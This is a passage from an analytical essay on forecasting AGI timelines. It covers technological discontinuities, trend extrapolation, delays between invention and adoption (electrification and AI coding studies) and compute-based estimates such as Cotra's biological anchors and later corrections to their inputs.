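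Rutherford, the world's leading expert, called the goal hopeless nine years before it was achieved. He was right about the methods of 1933, which used more energy than they released. A discovery whose timing nobody could have predicted then changed the outlook, and the work took four more years. The case supports keeping some probability on an early surprise, but it gives no reason to think that one is due. Even a forecaster who agreed with Szilard in 1933 could not have used his idea to work out that success would come in 1942.

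Both stories are famous because the doubters were wrong. Few people quote those who correctly doubted that alchemists would turn lead into gold. Forecasts about nuclear energy have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress?* that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Whether the history of nuclear energy makes experts look too pessimistic or too optimistic therefore depends on whether one looks at the years before or after 1942.

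A fair test would list everything that people at some past date hoped to build and count how much of it they built. Davidson proposed doing this for predictions made between about 1850 and 1920 that seemed ambitious or crazy at the time, but left it to future research.

### How often technologies jump

If technologies often leap far ahead of their past trends, AGI could arrive much sooner than a smooth extrapolation suggests. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, looked for such leaps in 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the brightness of lamps.

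AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a machine's performance was 600 units and had been rising by two a year. Five years later, a new model reaches 800. That gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years.

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more. Many of these depended on sparse data or on an unclear earlier trend. Twelve trends had a jump of over a century that AI Impacts judged to be a clear break with the past, and ten events caused all of them:

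| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
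| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of an explosive for its weight | About 7,000 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) jumped, but AI Impacts had looked for trends that were likely to jump. Many of its roughly ninety candidates came from people answering questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019), and people tend to suggest dramatic inventions. The group therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound.

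A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies (24%). In the discussion below the survey, its author guessed that about a third of the 12, or 8% of all 50, might meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. Both percentages are uncertain because readers disputed how the survey separated big jumps from smaller ones.

The average trend in AI Impacts' collection had 0.001 large, clear jumps a year, or about a 2% chance of one in any 20 years. Long ancient periods with few records lower that rate, while the choice of dramatic cases raises it. Neither of the collection's two measures of AI had a jump worth ten or more years of progress. One tracked the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other tracked errors in image recognition, including those of AlexNet, the neural network that won a major contest in 2012 and set off the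 modern AI boom. But AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results to compare AlexNet with.

Some of the jumps happened when steady improvement crossed a threshold. The Wrights' first plane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. Planes kept getting faster, but this didn't affect the Atlantic speed record until one could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. By then planes were about four times as fast as ships. Grace thinks an observer could have predicted the missile's jump in the same way, by watching the speed of rockets. For AI, this means that what people can use a system for can change suddenly without any sudden change in the system.

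Nuclear weapons are a stronger example of sudden progress. Over a thousand years, explosives had become about four times as powerful for their weight, and the first atomic bombs were more than 2,000 times as powerful for their weight as those explosives. Grace suggests several possible reasons for the jump, including a new source of energy, a project costing about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, a discovery made so late that it was already worth a huge effort, and the minimum amount of material that a chain reaction requires.

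People still disagree about how sudden the atomic bomb was. In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one writer argued that the physics alone did not make the bomb sudden, because producing enough uranium and plutonium was a large part of the progress. Another replied that the first writer had chosen the period and the measure to fit a story. The measure does matter. AI Impacts found no clear jump when it looked at explosive power per dollar.

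The steamship Great Eastern is a reason to be cautious about the hyperbolic curves used for world output. The size of British warships had been growing along a hyperbolic curve that reached infinity in the late 1860s. The Great Eastern, about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, appeared roughly a decade before that date. It ran at a loss for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

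### How far ahead a trend can be trusted

Most technologies improve without leaps on this scale, and Farmer and Lafond tested how well a forecaster could have predicted the costs of such technologies. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. For each past year, they calculated the average change in cost over the previous five years and assumed that it would continue. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts, which reached up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs.

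In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. The shocks don't fade, so a bad year leaves every later cost higher than it would have been. If a forecaster looks h years ahead using the changes from the past w years, the average squared error grows roughly in proportion to

h + h²/w

The first term comes from new shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. The second becomes the larger of the two in long-range forecasts, because a small mistake about the yearly rate adds up. With five years of data, the formula gives 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for one 20 years ahead. The typical error is proportional to the square root of these figures, so it is about nine times as large at 20 years. With 16 years of data, the 20-year figure falls to 45, which reduces the typical error by a third.

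The actual forecast errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but they were larger overall because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Beyond about 11 years, the forecasts showed signs of bias, with costs falling slightly more slowly than predicted. Simple extrapolation still worked well enough for Farmer and Lafond to attach probabilities to their forecasts. Solar panels had been getting about 10% cheaper each year, and Farmer and Lafond estimated a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

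Technologies that improved faster were also more erratic. Among the 53 technologies, the size of the yearly shocks was roughly three quarters of the yearly improvement, plus a small constant. This suggests that if a fast-improving technology is on trend to cross a threshold in five years, and the forecaster has five years of data, the standard error of the predicted date is about three years. The technology's speed hardly affects this error, because faster progress and larger shocks cancel out.

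Farmer and Lafond's results are encouraging for anyone extrapolating AI performance, but they make the method look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly become cheaper, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, and a forecaster in 1960 would not have known which ones to drop. They also measured costs in units that mean the same thing in every decade, such as dollars per kilowatt-hour. They complain that such units are hard to find even for televisions, and AGI has no agreed unit. Cost forecasts also concern products that already exist, so even a perfect forecast of electricity prices made in 1930 would not have shown when a nuclear reactor would first generate electricity.

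Forecasters can also extend a trend by total production instead of time. In 1936 Theodore Wright observed that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage every time the total number built doubled. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues tested this pattern, called an experience curve, on 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). They found that it forecast costs about as well as a simple trend over time.

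Forecasting a technology's cost from time and forecasting it from total production usually give similar results, because total production usually grows at a steady rate. If each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, and total production doubles every two years, both methods predict that the cost will fall by 20% every two years. The forecasts differ only when the growth of production speeds up or slows down. Lafond and colleagues also gave the experience curve, which uses total production, an advantage by assuming that the forecaster already knew future production.

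Davidson estimates the chance of AGI by counting either years or effort, measured in researchers or compute. The two methods give the same result while effort grows at its usual rate, but effort in AI has grown much faster than in most fields, so counting it doubled or tripled Davidson's estimated chance of AGI by 2036. A forecast based on effort therefore depends on how long people will keep increasing it. Davidson notes that the number of AI researchers cannot grow by 11% a year forever. Once it levels off, each year adds a smaller percentage to the total work done, and the yearly chance of AGI falls faster than it would if every year counted equally.

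## The delay between invention and wide use

AGI could exist for years before it changed the economy much, and the history of electricity gives a rough idea of how many. If a company began using AGI in 2030, and AGI took as long to raise productivity as electricity did in American factories, the gains would appear between about 2050 and 2070.

### Rebuilding the factory

The standard account of electricity's delayed effect comes from the economic historian Paul David's 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer." Economists at the time were puzzled that firms had bought so many computers while productivity grew so slowly. David replied that the dynamo, an electrical generator, had been just as slow to raise productivity. According to History News Network's summary of the paper, electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet an observer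 in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

A steam-powered factory ran on one huge engine. Belts carried its power to the machines, which all ran at the same speed, and owners built the factory on several floors around the engine. At first, many owners simply replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor. This gained them almost nothing, according to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's work.

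The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so they could be lighter, single-story buildings, and managers could arrange machines in the order materials passed through them. Firms had to learn by experiment how to run such a factory. Its workers had more autonomy, so firms also had to change how they hired and trained people.

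The delay was long because factories adopted electricity slowly and then needed time to rebuild around electric motors. In 1900, electricity still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, according to *The Productivity Paradox*. Sarma and colleagues, citing David and a 2020 study by Martin Fiszbein and co-authors, put the gap between first adoption and productivity gains across American manufacturing at two to four decades. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* points out that productivity can even appear to fall at first, because firms are paying for equipment and training that do not yet raise output.

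*Computer and Dynamo*, David's longer version of the argument, called both machines "general purpose engines". Economists now speak of general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use but each has to adapt to its own work. Some sceptics thought that electrification and computerization had little in common, and David later published further evidence against this view. Even if he was right, there have been only a few such technologies, so a delay of two to four decades is a rough guide at best.

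### The argument that AI will spread slowly too

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this history to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, and to take decades to do so. They divide the process into four stages, each with its own limits on speed:

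| Stage | What happens | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models | The cost of computing, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | Costly errors during real-world testing, and knowledge that organizations have never written down |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use a product | The time it takes to change habits and learn the product's risks |
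| Diffusion | Use spreads through society | The need to change firms, laws and social norms |

Their best evidence comes from decisions where mistakes can do serious harm. They had collected about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave or what will happen to them, such as a defendant's risk of committing a crime. Most used statistical methods that were decades old. One reason for caution is that newer systems can fail in ways that testing misses. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which made its predictions look better than they were.

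Safety also slows product development. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in only hours because it could play against itself and lose without harming anyone. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took over two decades because developers couldn't let the cars learn by crashing.

For evidence about everyday work, Narayanan and Kapoor relied on a survey from August 2024. It found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so rarely that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The survey is now more than two years old and predates the agents that do much of today's programming.

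### Where AI differs from electricity

AI reaches people through computers, phones and networks they already have, whereas a factory owner in 1890 who wanted electric power had to wait for a supply and then buy motors. Sarma and colleagues note that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. By late 2026, more than a billion people used AI. Programmers have adopted it the most. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over 70% of developers use it daily.

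Narayanan and Kapoor answered the point about ChatGPT in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025. They argued that the first 100 million users were largely curious early adopters, and that ChatGPT apparently took about another year to reach 200 million. People who have access to a product also don't necessarily use it well. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day.

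That last example also counts against them. GPT-5 picked the model automatically, and the guide itself reports that use of thinking models then rose dramatically. Users hardly had to learn anything because the company had changed the product, whereas a factory owner could not get unit drive that way.

The guide concedes that instant access has probably made AI spread slightly faster. The effect seems larger than that, since waiting for equipment was a large part of electricity's delay. But companies still need time to reorganize, and the experience with electricity around 1900 is more relevant to that part of the delay.

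AI might speed up reorganization too. A capable AI could write the software that connects it to a company's records, plan new ways of working and train the staff, whereas a dynamo could not redesign the factory around it. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the historical delays will recur. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles are outside the technology. They point to air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Better AI would not by itself make a government replace it. In a footnote, however, they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself.

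### More code, but not much more software

Software is a good place to look for the delay, because AI is unusually good at programming and few regulations limit its use there. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched developers who began using AI tools with similar developers and tracked how their work changed.

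People produced more code as their tools became more advanced. Commits (saved changes to code) rose by 40% with tools that complete a programmer's lines. The total gain reached 140% once developers also had agents that work alongside them, and 180% with agents that work on their own. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. Four large app marketplaces had moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

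Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work that AI did not speed up. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, far below one, the value that separates weak links from easy replacement in theories of growth. Suppose, in the standard formula for this elasticity, that AI and human effort start with equal weight and human effort stays the same. Multiplying AI effort by 2.8 then raises output by 24%, and an unlimited amount of AI effort raises it by only 26%.

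He and colleagues followed one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which someone normally reviews before it is added. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so the researchers regard its results as an upper bound on what most firms could expect.

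Among developers active in a given month, pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The changes also became larger, so developers had not just split their work into smaller pieces. AI probably did not cause all of the increase. To estimate its share, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. This figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods found average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, although the researchers think these methods understate gains that grow with use.

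Progress took time even in this favourable setting. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and grew further as they used it more, but the company approached its target only in the tenth month. The average gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the researchers could not distinguish the smaller gain from zero. Similarly, electricity did little for factories designed around steam. However, the newer repositories also used more modern programming tools, which may account for some of the difference.

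Review soon became the bottleneck. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. In an October 2026 survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 77.8% of 239 respondents also reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. The company handled the load mainly by having AI review more. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. Programmers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is mildly reassuring, but He and colleagues did not measure how useful the additional code was.

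The two studies are compatible because they measured different steps. A pull request comes after a commit but before a release. For agents that work alongside the programmer, IT Brew reports that the GitHub study found 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. A company could double its pull requests and still deliver far less than twice as much new software to its customers.

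### Whether better AI removes the bottleneck

In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) use the GitHub study to defend their thesis. They now accept that programmers adopted AI exceptionally fast, so their argument no longer depends on slow adoption, at least for software. They divide a programmer's work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering software that people will take responsibility for. They think AI has greatly reduced the work of writing software, but that better AI alone will not remove the need for people in the other two parts.

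The researchers who ran the GitHub study are less sure that the limit will last. They expect AI to be able to address the bottlenecks as it improves, according to Eastwood's MIT Sloan article, *AI boosts worker productivity*. The company that He and colleagues studied offers some support for this, since it handed much of its reviewing to AI within months. The elasticity of 0.25 describes how people and recent tools worked together, so it is weak evidence about AI that can also choose what to build and check the result.

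AGI, by definition, could do nearly all of that thinking. People would still make the decisions and approve the results only if customers, courts or managers wanted a person to be responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome this, and argue that societies can choose it through laws and shared norms. But the delay would then depend on political choices, for which the history of factory motors is a weak guide.

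### Which forecasts this affects

Evidence about delay matters most for forecasts of productivity, employment and economic growth, but also for forecasts of transformative AI. Delay may also help explain why surveys give late dates for full automation of labor, if some respondents were thinking about adoption. So far the effects on jobs look small. Narayanan and Kapoor report that New York State asks companies announcing mass layoffs whether AI was a cause, and that only one had said yes by late May 2026. That company accounted for 46 of about 25,000 workers, although companies may have reasons not to report AI as a cause.

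The same evidence is of almost no use for estimating when AGI will first exist. The forty years of electrification came after a working dynamo had been invented, so their length could not have helped anyone predict when that invention would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument for slow effects would hold even if AI capabilities kept advancing rapidly.

Some effects of AI could also arrive without wide use. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for organizations to adopt it. AI companies don't have to wait either, because they can use a new system in their own research as soon as it works. They may still run into the bottlenecks in deciding and reviewing that other software firms have met, which would limit how much AI speeds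 up work on AGI.

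## Computing power compared with the brain and with evolution

The human brain is the only working example of general intelligence, so some forecasters use it to estimate how much computation AGI will need. They then estimate when a developer will be able to afford that much. This gives a date for the capability itself, which forecasters cannot get from how earlier technologies spread.

### Reading a date off hardware prices

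The roboticist Hans Moravec made one of the best-known early estimates in *Mind Children* (1988). He put the brain at about 10^13 operations a second and, by extrapolating the fall in hardware prices, predicted that a supercomputer would match it by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he raised the figure to 10^14. He estimated that a computer could reproduce the retina's detection of edges and motion with about a billion instructions a second, then multiplied by 100,000 because the whole brain is about that many times as large as the retina. He expected cheap machines to reach that level in the 2020s.

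In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil instead estimated the brain's computing power from its connections. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020 and has long predicted human-level AI by 2029. His figure for the brain is 2,000 times Moravec's first estimate. If the computing that $1,000 buys doubles every year, reaching Kurzweil's figure takes 11 years longer.

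Joseph Carlsmith made a more thorough estimate for Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One method starts with the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each synapse passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, and reproducing the effect of one signal might take 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying the low figures gives 10^13 FLOP a second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10^17. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP a second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21.

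Hardware passed several of these figures without producing AGI. In 2008 the American supercomputer Roadrunner reached 10^15 operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure from 1988, but nobody had the software needed for AGI. Developers now produce AI software by training neural networks, and training a network takes far more computation than running the finished network for a second.

### Six estimates of the cost of training

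In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, according to Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimates how many floating-point operations (FLOP) it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. When Cotra released the draft, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that its numbers were "very much in flux".

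Cotra made six estimates, or anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"* summarizes them:

| Anchor | What the estimate is based on | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 35%, shared with long horizon |
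| Genome | A network with one parameter for each byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 35%, shared with short horizon |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all six figures are much too low.

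The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs in 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP a second, that comes to about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra's median is ten thousand times higher, because engineers seldom match nature's efficiency and because a low figure would have meant that AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft II, had a good chance of being trained with enough compute to be transformative.

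The evolution anchor treats natural selection as a single training run. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one had a nervous system like a nematode worm's. A total of 10^41 operations over the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons works out to about 10,000 operations a second for each animal.

The three horizon anchors assume that AI needs about as much processing power as a brain to do a second's worth of human thinking. A network of that size has a typical number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and more parameters require more training examples. The cost is then

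training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, such as three or four words of text. The middle term is the effective horizon, the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that learns to run a company might wait years. Cotra considered the horizon the largest uncertainty in the estimate, since it could be anything from one subjective second to a billion.

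The genome anchor uses a much smaller network, because a genome holds far less information than a brain. It assumes that training, like evolution, searches for a compact set of instructions and needs a long time to test each one.

### From operations to a year

Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford each amount of compute. She assumed that computing prices would halve about every 2.5 years until they had fallen a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. Spending on the largest training run would grow quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

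If effective compute is now E, the requirement is R, and effective compute multiplies by g each year, the wait in years is

log(R / E) / log(g)

GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, about a billionth of the short-horizon anchor. The gap closes in 30 years if effective compute doubles every year, because thirty doublings multiply it by about a billion, and in nine years if effective compute grows tenfold a year.

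Faster growth in effective compute also makes the choice of anchor less important. The short- and long-horizon medians are five orders of magnitude apart. Effective compute would cover that gap in 17 years if it doubled every year, and in five years if it grew tenfold every year.

The full calculation gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Cotra thought the model's early probabilities were too high, because regulation and other unforeseen obstacles could cause delay. Cotra also thought the later probabilities were too low, because researchers would have found other routes by then.

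### Whether brains can date machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive from the amount a brain uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he noted, but nobody could have predicted AGI by working out when computers would use 20 watts. He also argued that the compute AGI requires depends on what researchers know, and that a new method could reduce it by an amount that a forecast based on a steady halving time would miss.

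The comparison with watts goes too far. Developers have found that training the same kind of network with more compute improves it in a regular way, and nothing similar is true of electrical power. But this regularity does not show how much improvement AGI needs, so it does not answer Yudkowsky's doubt about the anchors themselves.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms of the method but still finds it useful for setting limits. Epoch AI similarly argues that training one giant model is an unusually brute-force way to build AI, so the date when it becomes affordable is a "soft upper bound" on when AI arrives by any route. If natural selection produced human intelligence with 10^41 operations, engineers should need fewer because they can direct their search.

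Even this limit is uncertain. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* suggests lowering it to 1.79 × 10^40, a small change on this scale. A larger problem is that Cotra counted only the computation done by neurons. A computer that repeated evolution would also have to simulate enough of the world animals evolved in, including its food, weather and predators.

David Roodman, who had modelled the growth of world output, objected mainly to Cotra's "ecumenical" way of combining the anchors, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. Cotra gave each anchor its own share of the probability. The usual Bayesian way to combine two measurements of the same quantity is to average them, with more weight on the more precise one. If one anchor gives 10^32 and another 10^37, each give or take two orders of magnitude, averaging gives 10^34.5 with a narrower range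 than either. Cotra's method keeps both peaks, which seems safer here because the anchors are rival theories of what AGI requires, and at most one of them may be right.

### Replacing biology with scaling laws

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2023, bases its estimate on scaling laws instead of the brain. These equations predict how a model's error at predicting text falls as training compute grows. The error has a floor above zero because human writing is partly unpredictable. The error above this floor measures how much the model's writing differs from a person's.

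This difference, d, is measured per token, which is a word or part of one. As a perfect judge reads the model's text, the natural logarithm of the odds that a machine wrote it rises by d per token on average. Since the logarithm of 100 is 4.6, the judge needs about 4.6/d tokens to be 100 to 1 sure. That is 46 tokens if d is 0.1, and 460 if d is 0.01. A model that could write a whole scientific paper without the judge detecting that a machine wrote it could presumably do the thinking that goes into one. Barnett and Besiroglu adjusted for the fact that human judges are less perceptive than a perfect one.

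Under the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model, d falls roughly as compute to the power −0.15. Making the undetectable text ten times as long therefore takes a few million times as much compute.

The Direct Approach's estimate is also an upper bound, since a model might do good science long before it could imitate a scientist's prose perfectly. Its main weakness is that it covers only the first stage of training. The error in predicting text does not reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The Direct Approach also replaces the guess about biology with a guess about how long a text has to be, which can also change the answer by many orders of magnitude.

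Whole brain emulation would use the brain more literally, by scanning one and running the copy on a computer. Epoch AI reviewed a model that estimates when the hardware, funding, scanners and neuroscience will each be ready, and takes the latest of the four dates. The model's median is 2064, with a 25% chance by 2050. It treats the four as independent, although better scanners would also speed up neuroscience.

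### Which inputs were wrong

In 2022, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* moved Cotra's personal median for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040. According to the update, the 2020 model had given about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Epoch AI reports that Cotra now thought less capable AI would be enough to count as transformative, and that scaling up existing methods was more likely to produce it.

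Forecasts from a 2022 tournament led to a later estimate. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy, predicted hardware costs, spending and algorithmic progress. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put their median answers into Cotra's model, left its anchors unchanged, and got a median date of about 2090.

The superforecasters' inputs were less accurate than Cotra's. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, uses a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with data from Epoch AI. Cotra was fairly close on spending and the price of computing but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, putting it at about 30% a year when it was about 200%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. At that rate, growth of nine orders of magnitude takes less than nine years instead of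 16.

Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but not on a goal nobody has reached. This caution explains only part of the error, because even the study's rate is a gain of only about 70% a year. Astral Codex Ten adds that recognizing images at AlexNet's level was an easy task with little room left for improvement, and that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks.

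Cotra had acknowledged that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noted this in a 2022 critique but put more emphasis on the model's dependence on hardware continuing to get cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than the model assumed. Hobbhahn also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain rates. Using a range for algorithmic progress would have given more probability to early dates.

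Using the corrected rates in a later version of the model that Davidson published in 2023, which also accounts for AI speeding up research, Crox got a date of 2030 for AGI. Astral Codex Ten treats this as a success for the method, because 2030 matches what many people now expect. But matching current opinion is a weak test, because nobody has built AGI and current opinion draws on the same trends. Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that the central dates from compute-based models fall in the 2030s.

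Yudkowsky's two predictions have had mixed results. He expected that a new method might make the calculation irrelevant, and as of early 2026 none had. He also argued that the true date was earlier than the model's, because if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something faster first. An earlier date looks right so far, although the faster progress has come from existing methods.

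### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress still differ by more than a factor of ten, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects several that are close together. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. A study of prices for openly available models found a gain of about 3 times a year, and in 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that it was about 4 times a year.

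Later estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many AI tests on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. They estimated that the compute needed for a given score falls about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates a fall of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025.

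MIRI's figure is so high partly because it includes gains from later stages of training, while the older estimate of threefold covers only the first stage. It also tracks the model that has reached each level of ability with the least computing power. That model may come from a company that is catching up, which can copy known methods and learn from a stronger model's answers. The leading company has no stronger model to learn from, so this rate is weak evidence of when anyone will first reach AGI.

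There may also be no single rate of algorithmic progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an invented example, a new design makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP 4 times as efficient. Whether a researcher called the design minor or a breakthrough would depend on the size of the run used to test it. Cotra multiplied compute by algorithmic gains, which assumes that the two are separate, but some algorithmic gains appear only when compute grows.

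### How large training runs are now

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Outside estimates had usually been too high. Kaplan's figure includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. Another commenter there notes that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more.

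GPT-3's training compute of 10^23 FLOP was at most about a thousand times less, so the raw compute behind these models grew only about threefold a year over six years. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's total spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Cotra's model needs the size of training runs, and a company's total spending is a poor guide to that because much of the money goes to serving customers and running experiments.

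If a Claude model reached its abilities with less training compute than outsiders assumed, they also underestimated the algorithmic progress behind it. Kaplan says algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, but he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, so comparing them with a model from 2026 means multiplying its compute by six years of algorithmic progress. At threefold a year the multiplier is about 730, and at sixfold it is about 47,000. The next table shows how far a run of 10^26 FLOP then is from each median, in orders of magnitude:

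| Anchor | Gap with threefold progress | Gap with sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Passed | Passed |
| Short horizon | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Genome | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Medium horizon | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Long horizon | 8.1 | 6.3 |
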